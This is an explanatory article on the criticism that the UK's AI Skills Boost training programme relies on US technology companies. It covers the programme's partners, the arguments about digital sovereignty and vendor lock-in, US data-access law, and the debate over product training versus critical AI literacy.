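# Criticism of the UK AI Skills Boost programme's reliance on US technology companies

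## The programme and the people who objected to it

AI Skills Boost is a joint programme of the UK government and industry that aims to train 10 million workers in artificial intelligence (AI) skills by 2030. It began in June 2025 with 11 companies as partners. On 28 January 2026 the government enlarged it and offered every adult free short courses in using AI at work. Within two weeks a group of academics and campaigners published two articles against it. They objected that the government was promoting courses from large US technology companies, that the programme would make Britain more dependent on those companies, and that learning to operate a product is a poor substitute for learning to judge the technology behind it.

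### What the government announced

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, presented the offer in a speech at Bloomberg's London offices. Her ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ran the programme. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, a UK government press release of the same day, sets out the terms. The courses are online, and the shortest take less than 20 minutes. They teach people to use simple AI tools for tasks like drafting text and office administration.

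Anyone who finishes one of the courses gets a virtual badge to show on a CV or social media profile. Skills England, the government body that assesses the country's skills needs, checked the courses against its new "AI foundation skills for work benchmark", a list of what a beginner should learn. Its chair, Phil Smith (2026), listed four of the skills in a blog post, *AI Skills Boost*: understanding the risks and consequences of using AI, writing prompts and adjusting settings, reading trends from simple dashboards, and automating routine tasks. Smith says the badge confirms that the holder has learned everything in the benchmark, though a course can take only 20 minutes.

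The government also raised the programme's target. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set it at 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce, when he launched the programme at London Tech Week in June 2025. In January it rose to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms. Ministers said that new partners, including the National Health Service (NHS), made the higher target possible. The change seems to have come late, because the consultancy PwC UK (2026), the programme's delivery partner, still gave the target as 7.5 million in its own release on the day of the January announcement, as did the Accenture and Salesforce executives quoted in the government's release.

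Ministers called AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since the founding of the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. They were comparing the 10 million people they hoped to reach with the roughly 2 million who hold Open University degrees. The comparison shows the scale of their ambition but very little about the training, since a degree takes years.

They also announced that the programme had already delivered a million courses. The exact figure was 1,001,147. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), the UK government's explainer on the programme, states that this covers every AI course the 11 original partners had delivered since June 2025, up to and including training in machine learning engineering, and that the learners include the partners' own employees. The figure counts completed courses, so someone who completed five is counted five times.

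### A programme, a website and 14 courses

Much of the commentary confuses three things with similar names. AI Skills Boost is the whole programme, meaning the target, the partners and all the training they count towards the target. The AI Skills Hub is a website that PwC built for the government agency Innovate UK. It lists several hundred courses from many providers. The foundation courses are the 14 on that website that had passed Skills England's check at launch and lead to the badge.

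The website predates the programme. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that includes Innovate UK, invited bids for it in July 2024 (UKRI, 2024) and announced the award in January 2025 (UKRI, 2025), five months before Starmer's launch. The site was originally meant to help businesses adopt AI by closing gaps in their skills. In January 2026 the government revamped it and made it the entry point to the new offer.

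The name "AI Skills Boost" was used inconsistently. DSIT used it for the whole initiative, Smith used it on the same day for the package of courses, and a Google executive spoke of the "AI Skills Boost hub". The OECD, in its database of AI policies, describes the website as a flagship of TechFirst, delivered with 23 major technology companies. But TechFirst is a £187 million scheme to bring digital skills and AI into classrooms and communities, and the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* of June 2025 listed the target for workers separately. The partners also include the NHS and two ministries, so they are not all technology companies. Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub*, a critique of the site, opens with the question of what the site was called.

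The confusion matters because a complaint can be true of one of these things and false of another. The claim that the training comes only from US companies is about the 14 foundation courses. Reports of courses that no longer exist, or that cost thousands of pounds, are about the wider catalogue. Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, the earlier of the two critical articles, counted 595 courses in that catalogue at launch. The £187 million that appears in some accounts is TechFirst's budget, not the cost of the website.

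### The partners

The UK government's *Tech giants join government to kick off plans* of June 2025 lists the 11 founding partners as Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. Three are British: the bank Barclays, the telecoms company BT and the accounting software maker Sage. Seven are American. Accenture, a consultancy, has its headquarters in Dublin, though its shares trade in New York.

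Thirteen more joined in January 2026, with PwC listed separately as delivery partner. Four are companies: the American firms Cisco, Cognizant and Pax8, and Multiverse, a British training firm that Euan Blair founded. The others are public bodies (the NHS, the Department for Education and the Department for Work and Pensions), the Local Government Association, and five business organisations: the British Chambers of Commerce, the Confederation of British Industry, the Federation of Small Businesses, the Institute of Directors and techUK. These are British too, but several joined more to bring in learners than to make courses. The Confederation of British Industry, for instance, promised to point its members to resources, and the Local Government Association promised to encourage take-up of the foundation courses. In June 2026 Adobe (2026) announced that it had joined, and ICAEW (2026), the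 accountants' professional body, described itself as a strategic partner.

So British companies were in the programme from the start, but the ten critics wrote in Computer Weekly that all 14 courses with a badge came from big US organisations. Smith named Accenture among the companies that developed the courses, so the critics seem to be counting it as American. Sage's chief executive mentioned the company's own introductory AI course in the January release. If the critics' count is right, that course did not have the badge at launch.

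### Why the government turned to these companies

The government's case starts from how few British firms were using AI. Ministers said that one in six were in mid-2025, and that firms with fewer than ten employees were 45% less likely to use it than firms with 250 or more. The 45% figure compares rates of 24.3% and 44.4%. Those rates cannot come from the same measure as the one in six, because most firms have fewer than ten employees, and if 24% of those used AI, the overall rate could not be as low as 17%. Most firms were not using AI on either measure.

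Only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work, according to research the government said it was releasing that day. The source is probably *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a study the polling company Ipsos carried out for DSIT between November 2023 and March 2025. If so, the figure was at least ten months old when ministers used it, which is a long time given how fast people's use of AI changes.

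The government justified using technology companies by pointing to their reach, since they already had courses, platforms and learners. Microsoft said it had trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK, Google said it had trained 1.2 million people across Britain since 2015, and Cisco said its academy had taught close to 600,000 since 1998. These are the companies' own counts, but they would be large even if substantially overstated. Nathan Hancock, who runs Adobe in the UK, argued that only programmes of this type can work at the speed and scale required, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Neither of the critics' articles explains how smaller, independent organisations would reach 10 million people, or even one million.

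This reach also worries the critics. The partners count outside learners, whom the UK government's explainer describes as "customers, clients, platform users". A supplier can reach its own customers quickly to train them, but it also has a reason to keep them as customers.

### Who wrote the two critiques

The article in Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine for IT professionals, is an opinion piece by ten outside authors and does not state the magazine's own position. Computer Weekly covered the launch separately as news. The article refers to the January launch as "last month" and was online by 8 February 2026, so it dates from early February.

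Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’*, followed on 10 February in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy. It has five authors:

- Elinor Carmi, a senior lecturer in data politics at City St George's, University of London
- Tania Duarte, founder of We and AI, a non-profit that works on AI literacy
- Mark Wong, head of social and urban policy at the University of Glasgow
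- Susan Oman, a senior lecturer in data, AI and society at the University of Sheffield
- Tim Davies, research director of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI

All five had also signed the Computer Weekly article, along with Bruna Martins of Tecer Digital, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia of Kairoi, Steph Wright of Our AI Collective, the independent researcher Cinzia Pusceddu and Dylan Orchard, a postgraduate at King's College London. The two pieces share an almost identical sentence about the 14 courses and their US makers. Because the same five people signed both, agreement between the pieces adds no evidence. The later article is more careful where the two differ. The ten stated that the website cost £4.1 million, whereas Carmi and colleagues wrote that it may have cost that much and that they did not know the precise amount.

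Several of the critics run or study the kind of teaching they want the government to fund. Carmi researches data and AI literacy. Duarte's organisation keeps a library of teaching resources, and the ten ended their article by inviting readers to contribute to it. The five complained that public money was not going to the local and community organisations that have taught these subjects for years. The critics did not hide these interests, and far less money is at stake for them than for Google or Microsoft. Their interests are a reason to want outside evidence before accepting that their own kind of teaching would do better, but not a reason to doubt what they report about the courses, which anyone can check.

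Some criticism came from elsewhere. Content Design London's reviewers assessed the website's writing and design. In *AI training in the UK*, Montague-Hellen (2026) asked what kind of AI literacy the initiative provides and who benefits from it. She runs the library at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and is not one of the ten.

### From the open letter to the new tender

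The dispute began before the January launch and outlasted the ministry that ran the programme.

- 8 July 2025: Connected by Data sent ministers an open letter from about 70 academics, campaigners and community members, asking for investment in AI literacy for everyone.
- 28 August 2025: Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, replied that officials would be in touch to arrange a meeting.
- September 2025: Starmer reshuffled his government, and Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary.
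- 28 January 2026: Kendall announced the free courses and the 10 million target.
- February 2026: The two critical articles appeared, and members of the same group opened a second letter for signature.
- 8 June 2026: The government raised its count to more than 1.7 million finished courses, in the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.
- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and broke up DSIT.
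- 10 August 2026: A tender went out for a single website to replace the existing ones, under the title DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026).

The critics' accounts of the promised meeting differ slightly. In Computer Weekly, the ten wrote that both DSIT and the Department for Education had agreed to meet and that "the offer was rescinded". Davies, one of the ten, gave a milder account in *Digital Skills* (2026), writing that reshuffles intervened and no meeting took place despite his group's reminders. He had earlier published Clark's reply in full in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025), where he mentioned only a brief email from the Department for Education. On that record, DSIT discourteously let an offer lapse but did not withdraw it.

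Burnham has led the government since July, and DSIT no longer exists as a ministry. Kendall lost her post on his first day, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*, which described DSIT as folded into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. But AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Kanishka Narayan, formerly a junior minister at DSIT, became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, and he attends cabinet.

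The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists the adoption of AI across the economy among Narayan's duties. This is the closest fit to AI Skills Boost, which the list does not name. DSIT was still the named issuer of the August tender, three weeks after Burnham announced the ministry's end. By November the Cabinet Office was announcing AI training, beginning with more than £800,000 for four projects in Barnsley (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026).

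## The argument that the programme weakens UK digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the technology, data and suppliers it depends on. The House of Lords Library (2026), which briefs peers, found little agreement on what digital sovereignty would look like in practice, and noted that Britain has no overall strategy for achieving it. Some people take it to mean self-sufficiency, while the consultancy Public Digital emphasises agency, the capacity to make deliberate decisions rather than have circumstances force them. The case against AI Skills Boost requires only this second, more modest definition. Critics argue that Britain is becoming dependent on a few US companies, and that the government is contributing to this despite saying it wants the opposite.

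### From a free course to a national dependence

Neither of the two critical articles sets the argument out in order. Pieced together from both, it goes roughly like this:

1. Workers learn to use AI on products that US companies make.
2. Employers buy the products their staff already know.
3. Subscription money and workplace data go to those companies.
4. British AI firms find fewer customers, so fewer of them grow.
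5. The state has nowhere else to buy, and loses bargaining power over prices, data and regulation.

The critics support the first step of this argument with evidence of who made the foundation courses. They also cite real evidence that US authorities can access data held by US companies. But they assume that employers buy the products their staff were trained on, and that British AI firms lose sales as a result. The ten also wrote in Computer Weekly that money was leaving the country to fund big technology companies, but gave no figures.

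Some money surely leaves Britain, but it is hard to say how much of it the programme could affect. The foundation courses are free, so any outflow would come later, through subscriptions. Part of what British customers pay stays in Britain as wages, data centres and tax. The UK's digital services tax raised £808 million in 2024–25, although it applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, not office software. *Dépendances numériques*, from the French defence website Theatrum Belli, reports that a French parliamentary inquiry put public spending on software from non-European suppliers at about €1.5 billion a year. The critics offer no equivalent figure for Britain, and the French one leaves out private employers, who are most of the market for workplace AI.

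There is better evidence that dependence weakens the state's bargaining power, though none of it concerns training. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, told a parliamentary committee that the state had tried to favour British cloud companies. The best placed of them, UKCloud, went bust in 2022, and the only workable alternatives were American. Forzani conceded that the government had less leverage than it might think, Tech Monitor reported in 2025. Mike Bracken, a former head of the Government Digital Service, disagreed. He thinks the British state is a large enough buyer to set common standards and make suppliers compete on them, but that it lacks the will.

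Dependence on US technology companies could also hurt Britain in trade talks. The US government has reportedly pressed Britain to change its online safety law and its digital services tax, and in December 2025 it suspended a technology deal under which US companies had promised tens of billions of pounds of investment. Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning had warned of something like this three months earlier in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. They asked how sovereign British infrastructure could be if American companies paid for, built and ran it. Their worry is serious, but it concerns data centres and capital. Giving ten million people AI skills badges would add to it only if their training changed what Britain buys.

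### Whether training locks customers in

Customers are locked in when changing supplier would take so much money, time or relearning that they stay. Most of the critics' case depends on lock-in, because without it a short course in a US product would have no lasting effect on which supplier people choose.

According to the House of Lords Library, a House of Commons committee examined why public bodies struggle to leave suppliers like Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. The committee named the cost of getting out of long contracts, technical complexity, proprietary technology and peculiar data formats, and described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with the situation. It did not list staff training among the obstacles. Tech Monitor reported that the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had provisionally concluded that no British cloud company could compete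 effectively with the large US ones. A customer who wants to switch therefore has few alternatives, regardless of how its staff were trained.

Google, a founding partner of AI Skills Boost, also considers lock-in a real problem in the industry, but it blames contracts. Google Cloud's head of public affairs, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that older companies trap customers by legal means and that Google suffers from it. He seems to have meant Microsoft. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), he also praised the British regulator's work on the subject.

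The critics' only evidence for lock-in through learning is a slide that Carmi and colleagues quote from US court documents about Google's efforts to get its software into schools: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The slide is decent evidence of what somebody at Google hoped for, and it makes it harder to see free training as charity. But it is weak evidence about AI Skills Boost, because it doesn't show that the hope was realised, and because schoolchildren may use the same software for years, whereas the programme's courses for adults are short.

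Carmi and colleagues argue that AI companies are losing money and need many more users to fund themselves through subscriptions or advertising, so they push into education, government and workplaces. This motive is plausible for some companies and explains why a supplier would want to train people, but it does not show whether the training works as marketing.

Neither article cites a study that follows trained workers to see what their employers bought next. A useful study would give some firms a supplier's course and similar firms a neutral one, then compare their software bills a year or two later. Counting how many trained firms became customers would mislead, because the partners' learners include people who were customers already. If a firm with Microsoft licences sends its staff on a Microsoft course and renews the following year, the course may not have influenced the renewal.

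The critics' assumption is most believable for small firms, where the person who took the course may also be the one who buys the software. In a large company, an IT department makes that choice, and an employee's course badge has very little influence. The programme explicitly targets small firms, so the combined effect could be significant. But a small firm can often cancel a monthly subscription without much trouble, at least until its files and routines depend on the product.

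### The action plan, the speech and the French comparison

The critics also accuse the government of contradicting itself. The ten called the programme the opposite of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which they described as new and which aims to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The plan does use that phrase, but it dates from January 2025, a year before the free courses. In the same passage, ministers said that Britain should be the best state partner for companies building the most advanced AI, and that they wanted "true national champions" in critical parts of the industry. Courses from Google and Microsoft are consistent with seeking partners but do nothing to create national champions. That is a fair criticism, though a smaller one than calling the programme the opposite of the plan.

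Their account of Kendall's speech has a similar problem. They wrote that she first called AI too important to leave entirely to other countries, and then said that Britain's strategy was to adopt existing technologies based overseas. The first half is accurate. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, named defence, financial services and healthcare as the areas where such dependence would be worst. She then said that Britain should not try to outbuild the US or China in data centres, but could win the race to adopt AI. The published text does not mention overseas technology at that point, and the party-political remarks the government cut from it were in two other places. Elsewhere in the speech she promised to "buy British wherever we can".

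The critics reported their own inference as her words, but the inference is reasonable. Her stated ambition was for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and if most of the tools on sale are American, it will mostly adopt American tools. This is more awkward because the programme's partners include the NHS and Barclays, which extends it into two of the three areas she had named as sensitive.

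The ten contrasted Kendall's speech with an announcement by President Macron that France would phase out its dependence on US technology companies. France's announcement that week was narrower. On 26 January 2026, two days before the speech, the minister for the civil service, David Amiel, said that a French video-calling tool would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom in all government departments by 2027, according to Euronews' *France to ditch US platforms Microsoft Teams, Zoom for ‘sovereign platform’* (2026). Amiel did describe the aim broadly, as ending the use of non-European products. The heise online article *France replaces MS Teams and Zoom with its own video conferencing software* quotes him on the risk of exposing scientific exchanges and sensitive data to outsiders.

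The French economy ministry expected the tool, Visio, to save €1 million a year for every 100,000 people who switched. Visio also shows what sovereignty can mean in practice. It builds on LiveKit, an open-source project from a company in California, as The Stack's *France to scrap Zoom, Meet, Webex for homegrown rival* pointed out. Because the code is open, the French state can run and change it without the company's permission. On this view, control depends much more on the licence and on who runs the servers than on where the programmers live.

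France followed up in April 2026, when its digital directorate gathered ministers, public bodies and companies to work on reducing dependence on non-European technology, according to DINUM (2026). Yet the parliamentary inquiry that reported in July described France as "vassalised". It cited the gendarmerie as the exception, a police force that moved to free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on under 2% of its workstations. The gendarmes had to learn new programs, which suggests that an organisation can change its software habits if it wants to.

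All of this concerns what the French state buys for its own employees, so the closest British equivalent would be a change in the software that civil servants use, not in who teaches the public. France has vendor training too. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the inquiry that the company had announced plans in 2024 to train a million French people to use AI, as part of a €4 billion investment. The comparison shows that a government can be much more determined than Britain's to reduce its dependence, but not that France found a better way to train its workers.

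### Microsoft's testimony and the CLOUD Act

The critics' most concrete worry is about data. The ten wrongly quoted Microsoft as admitting that US authorities "can compel access to data held by American cloud providers", wherever the data is stored. The quote comes from Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Microsoft, in an article by Kunert for The Register.

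Microsoft's statement was narrower. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without French agreement. He said that he could not, and that no such transfer had ever happened. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and local administrations, as heise online's *Not sovereign* explains.

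The misquotation is careless, but Boost had the law roughly right. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 lets US authorities require US-based companies to hand over data they host, even when it is outside the United States. US authorities could therefore order Microsoft to hand over a British employer's files, even if they are stored in a London data centre.

The ten went further and wrote that Microsoft would honour any request from the US government. De Bilbao's evidence in May 2026, also under oath, contradicts that. She said that a request for the content of customers' files needs a judge, and probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a specific serious crime. She also said that Microsoft routinely challenges requests and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. She has a strong reason to make the law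 sound mild. heise online reported that Microsoft can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded.

Her reassurance was also incomplete. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked the companies about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a separate US law under which federal agencies can demand information. Google's representative said US rules allowed the company to give figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Amazon's said no request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. The British government appears to know little more than the French MPs did. In March 2026 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that his ministry had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for government data, although an earlier official decision on data transfers to the US had considered the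 Act.

Very little of this applies to taking a course. A course website may store a learner's name, email address and list of finished lessons. Someone using an AI assistant at work may paste in a client's contract, a patient's letter or next year's prices, which an employer would not want a foreign government to read. The exposure depends on the tool, not the training. A worker who learned from Google but uses a tool that a British firm hosts on its own servers sends nothing to Google, while one who pastes a contract into ChatGPT gives it to a US company even if they never took a course. A good course might even reduce the risk, since the official benchmark includes understanding the consequences of using AI, which could cover what not to paste.

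The data argument therefore works only if the training changes which tools people use, which critics assume without showing. It would still be worth raising with employers who are about to choose a tool.

Events since February have made another risk, losing access altogether, easier to take seriously. In June 2026 the US government put temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and OpenAI faced similar restrictions on GPT-5.6. All three models were available again within weeks, but the critics can now point to a US decision that kept AI models from foreign users, which they could not do when they wrote. A smaller precedent came in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it never stopped serving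 the court itself. Matthias Bauer, who directs a think tank on trade policy, has said he is "highly sceptical" that Washington would cut off Britain or Europe as a whole, and he may well be right.

### The case for teaching American products anyway

Kendall's answer to the critics was, in effect, that adoption and domestic production go together. She argued that, historically, the countries that gained most from technologies like steam power were those that used them most widely, not always those that invented them, and that wide use then created demand for more innovation. The argument's weakness is that this demand may not go to British firms. If British offices want better AI assistants and only American companies sell them, their spending funds American research. British firms gain if they build on those assistants or sell to customers who have grown comfortable with AI.

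The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also argues that most countries will get further by deploying AI widely than by racing to build the largest models. It says the US and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. In IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026), Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance went further, saying that reliance on US-controlled technology was "far from a bad thing" and that companies like OpenAI and Google could deliver returns immediately. George Tziahanas of the data company Archive360 preferred customers to use several AI tools so that no one supplier could lock them in. Both sell services to businesses that use AI, so they gain from faster adoption.

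The courses had few British alternatives to teach. Forbes magazine's April 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies included 44 American companies and one British one, Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Kendall's list of British successes also included Wayve, which works on self-driving cars, Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery, and the voice company ElevenLabs. None of these offers a substitute for the general assistants that office workers use to draft emails and summarise documents. British firms have barely entered that market, so they have few customers there to lose. Critics can reply that British firms never will enter it if every newcomer learns on a foreign product, but computing costs and a shortage of capital look like far bigger obstacles than a free course.

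The ten also doubted that the programme would develop homegrown AI talent. It probably won't, because lessons in writing prompts do not train engineers, but that would be true even if British companies had made every course. The government funds the training of engineers separately, for example with £12 million for doctoral training in chip design.

Much of what a beginner learns should carry over from one product to another. People write prompts in ordinary English, and someone who has learned to give Microsoft's assistant clear instructions and check its answers can do the same with Google's or with an open model. Knowledge of settings menus and automation tools, which the official benchmark also covers, carries over less easily, so the critics' argument is stronger for courses that spend more time on them.

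The government and the programme's critics disagree about what dependence is. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in July 2026 that the government worried less about relying on any single country than about narrow supply chains and single points of failure. He wants Britain to buy from several suppliers so that it can bargain with them. AI Skills Boost does reasonably well by that test, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM compete with one another, and a customer who dislikes one company's prices can switch to another. The critics count countries instead of companies, so they think the programme does badly, because all four companies are American. Which test is right depends on the threat. Having several US suppliers protects a buyer against one company raising its prices or going bankrupt, but not against a US court order or export control, which can apply to all of them at once.

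### What the government spends on British AI

The government can also point to its separate spending on British AI. In April 2026 it launched a £500 million Sovereign AI fund to invest in British companies, which Kendall had previewed in her January speech. According to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*, she called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment in a speech at RUSI the same month. In it, she defined AI sovereignty as cutting excessive dependence in "key national strategic priorities", which presumably do not include office software.

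Ministers now give the total as £1.6 billion by adding £1.1 billion for AI hardware. The House of Lords Library describes that £1.1 billion as public and private investment, and £750 million of it is for a single supercomputer for researchers. The unit behind the fund lists partnerships with two foreign firms, Anthropic (American) and Cohere (Canadian), among its achievements. Microsoft alone had promised £22 billion for AI infrastructure and operations in Britain, 44 times the size of the fund.

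The government made its first purchases under this policy on 2 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme. The scheme was worth £100 million when ministers opened it in August under the title *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Arondite, a defence company, gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword, founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford, gets £2 million to give government access, on computers in Britain, to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026) reports that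 Doubleword will also help officials compare these models with closed ones hosted overseas, on real government work.

Both projects tackle lock-in directly. If they work, Arondite's software will let the Ministry of Defence drop a supplier without rebuilding anything, and Doubleword's will give government an alternative that no foreign company can withdraw. They do more for sovereignty than any choice of training course could, but together they come to only £5.1 million, under 3% of the scheme. By comparison, Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that Google had won a £400 million deal to build a cloud for the same ministry.

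This spending shows the critics were wrong if they meant the government had given up on British AI, but it does little for the workers they were writing about. The procurement scheme pays for research and testing before a product goes on general sale, with most contracts likely to be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. A bookkeeper who finishes a foundation course this winter and wants an AI assistant will still choose mainly among American ones. The government could do more for these workers at little cost by giving its badge to a course that uses open models, or one that has learners try the same task on several products.

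## The argument that product training displaces critical AI literacy

Carmi and colleagues object to what the courses teach as well as to their dependence on US companies. They want people to learn to judge AI and to have a say over it, and they think the government has instead offered lessons in operating it. A course that had learners try one task on several companies' products would therefore not satisfy them, though it would address much of the complaint about dependence on the US.

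### What the critics mean by AI literacy

The critics want what they call critical AI literacy. The open letter of July 2025 defines it in a footnote as going beyond technical training to cover the social and environmental effects of particular technologies and "the structural forces that shape them". *Critical AI literacy for all* (Davies, 2025) reproduces the letter in full.

Carmi and colleagues wrote that the official courses seem to leave out how to use AI for your own benefit and your community's, what your rights are, how to negotiate its use in different settings, and whether to use it at all. If a care company gave its staff an AI tool that writes up home visits, for example, a product course would show a carer how to dictate notes and correct the draft. A course in critical AI literacy would also teach her to ask who keeps the recordings, whether her manager can use them to rate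 her work, and whether some visits should go unrecorded. It would cover how to raise these questions with the company or a union, and what to do if she would rather write the notes herself.

Researchers mostly use "AI literacy" to mean something narrower. Rob Procter of Warwick University compared the main definitions in an evidence review for DSIT's research project on AI skills for life and work. One of the most cited, by Long and Magerko, covers the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They break this down into 17 competencies, of which 15 concern what AI is, what it can do and how it works, one concerns how people should use it, and one concerns how they perceive it. Another framework, by Ng and colleagues, has four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating it, and ethics.

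A course that taught only prompt-writing would fall short of both frameworks, but neither has a heading for bargaining over AI or refusing it. *Why Critical AI Literacy Matters* (Davies, 2025), by contrast, includes "resistance to technological coercion". To most of these researchers, being critical means being able to judge whether a system works well and what harm it might do. The critics of AI Skills Boost also want people to ask who gains from the system and who decided to install it, so a course could meet the academic definitions and still not satisfy them.

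### The democratic argument

Carmi and colleagues wrote that the courses train people to be "better workers and better consumers". Workers and consumers can choose how to use a product, and sometimes which one to buy, but citizens can also ask whether a council or a hospital should have bought it. Carmi and colleagues fear that if the state trains people only as workers and consumers, people will come to see AI as inevitable and leave decisions about it to ministers and companies.

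Kendall's statements give this argument some support. In the UK government's launch release, she said that change was inevitable but its consequences were not. Her ambition for Britain to adopt AI faster than the rest of the G7 leaves very little room to debate whether the country should adopt it, though there is still plenty of room to debate how it should do so.

Two of the ten critics, Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, had made the argument at greater length before the programme existed. In *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a poverty charity, they argued that people who lack facts about AI fall back on science fiction, and that people who understand the basics can use that knowledge as voters, campaigners or union members. As examples of successful challenges, they cited the Home Office dropping a discriminatory algorithm and ministers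 abandoning the one that had graded A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, during the pandemic.

These examples show that the public can defeat a bad algorithm. But the same essay criticises the UK for never having had a nationwide AI literacy programme, so people succeeded both times without one. Pupils whose grades had fallen could see that something was wrong without taking a course.

The research behind the argument is also thin. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a media literacy programme that strengthened teenagers' intention to take part in civic life, but intending to take part is not the same as doing so. They write that "we might suppose" AI literacy could have a similar effect, which is about as much as this evidence supports, but in the next paragraph they call the benefits "proven".

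The critics also want citizens to have power that no course can give them. Carmi and colleagues complain that the AI Skills Hub gives citizens no access to decision-making, but no training website could. A carer who knows that she may object to a recording tool still needs a manager who will listen. Teaching would help more where people already have rights they don't know about, such as their rights over personal information under data protection law. That is a good reason to include rights in a course, but the critics offer no evidence that a course without them makes people less willing to object to AI.

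### From the 2021 roadmap to the second letter

Calls for public AI literacy predate the programme. In January 2021 the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, set out in its *AI Roadmap* (AI Council, 2021) to make Britain one of the best places to live with AI, as well as to work with it and develop it. The roadmap proposed that every child should leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, what questions to ask about it, what risks to look out for and what it might mean for society. Otherwise, the council warned, the country would make poor decisions and be vulnerable to hype and misplaced fear.

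For adults, the council proposed an Online Academy for AI. It would start with entry-level material, ideally with a recognised credential, and would also support local projects in which the public discussed new uses of AI. The council wanted a lasting institution rather than "a single educational or promotional campaign". Five years later, the AI Skills Hub offers online beginners' courses with a badge at the end, much like the entry-level part of this plan, but has no equivalent of the local projects.

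The ten cited the roadmap in Computer Weekly as early advice to teach more than practical skills. That is a fair reading, but the council also wanted people to become confident users of AI products and evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia say that the National AI Strategy, published later in 2021, left out every recommendation on public AI literacy. Procter is slightly less critical, finding that the strategy mentioned courses for computing teachers but concentrated on universities and "bootcamps" for people who had left school.

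Starmer's announcement of a skills drive in June 2025 prompted the July letter. According to *Open Letter to the UK Government* (Davies, 2025), the drafters drew on a meeting of the Charity AI Taskforce and a network of civil society groups, collected signatures through June, and sent the letter to Starmer, Kyle and Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary.

In July 2025, the letter's signatories asked the government to concentrate on "scaling and sustaining" critical AI literacy programmes for all citizens, and requested a meeting to discuss how to create them. They wanted teaching materials that did not depend on individual companies, and a role for libraries and community groups. They did not specify a budget, number of learners or timetable, though they thought "modest investments" would be enough. They wanted these programmes alongside practical training rather than instead of it.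 They welcomed the government's £187 million for digital skills, and the note above the letter called for "complementary investment".

About half of the 70 signatories listed a university as their affiliation. Four listed CILIP, the professional body for librarians, and at least three were members of the public who had taken part in consultations about AI. Seven of the ten critics signed. No signatory listed a trade union, a noticeable gap in a campaign that wants workers to negotiate over AI.

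The letter's main British example was Living with AI, a free online course from the Scottish AI Alliance. The list of signatures shows that Steph Wright signed on behalf of the alliance, but the letter does not mention that Duarte's organisation, We and AI, helped to create the course. The course may well be excellent, and it is independent of the technology industry, as the letter says, but some of the people recommending it had helped to make it. They gave no figures on how many people had finished it or what they had learned.

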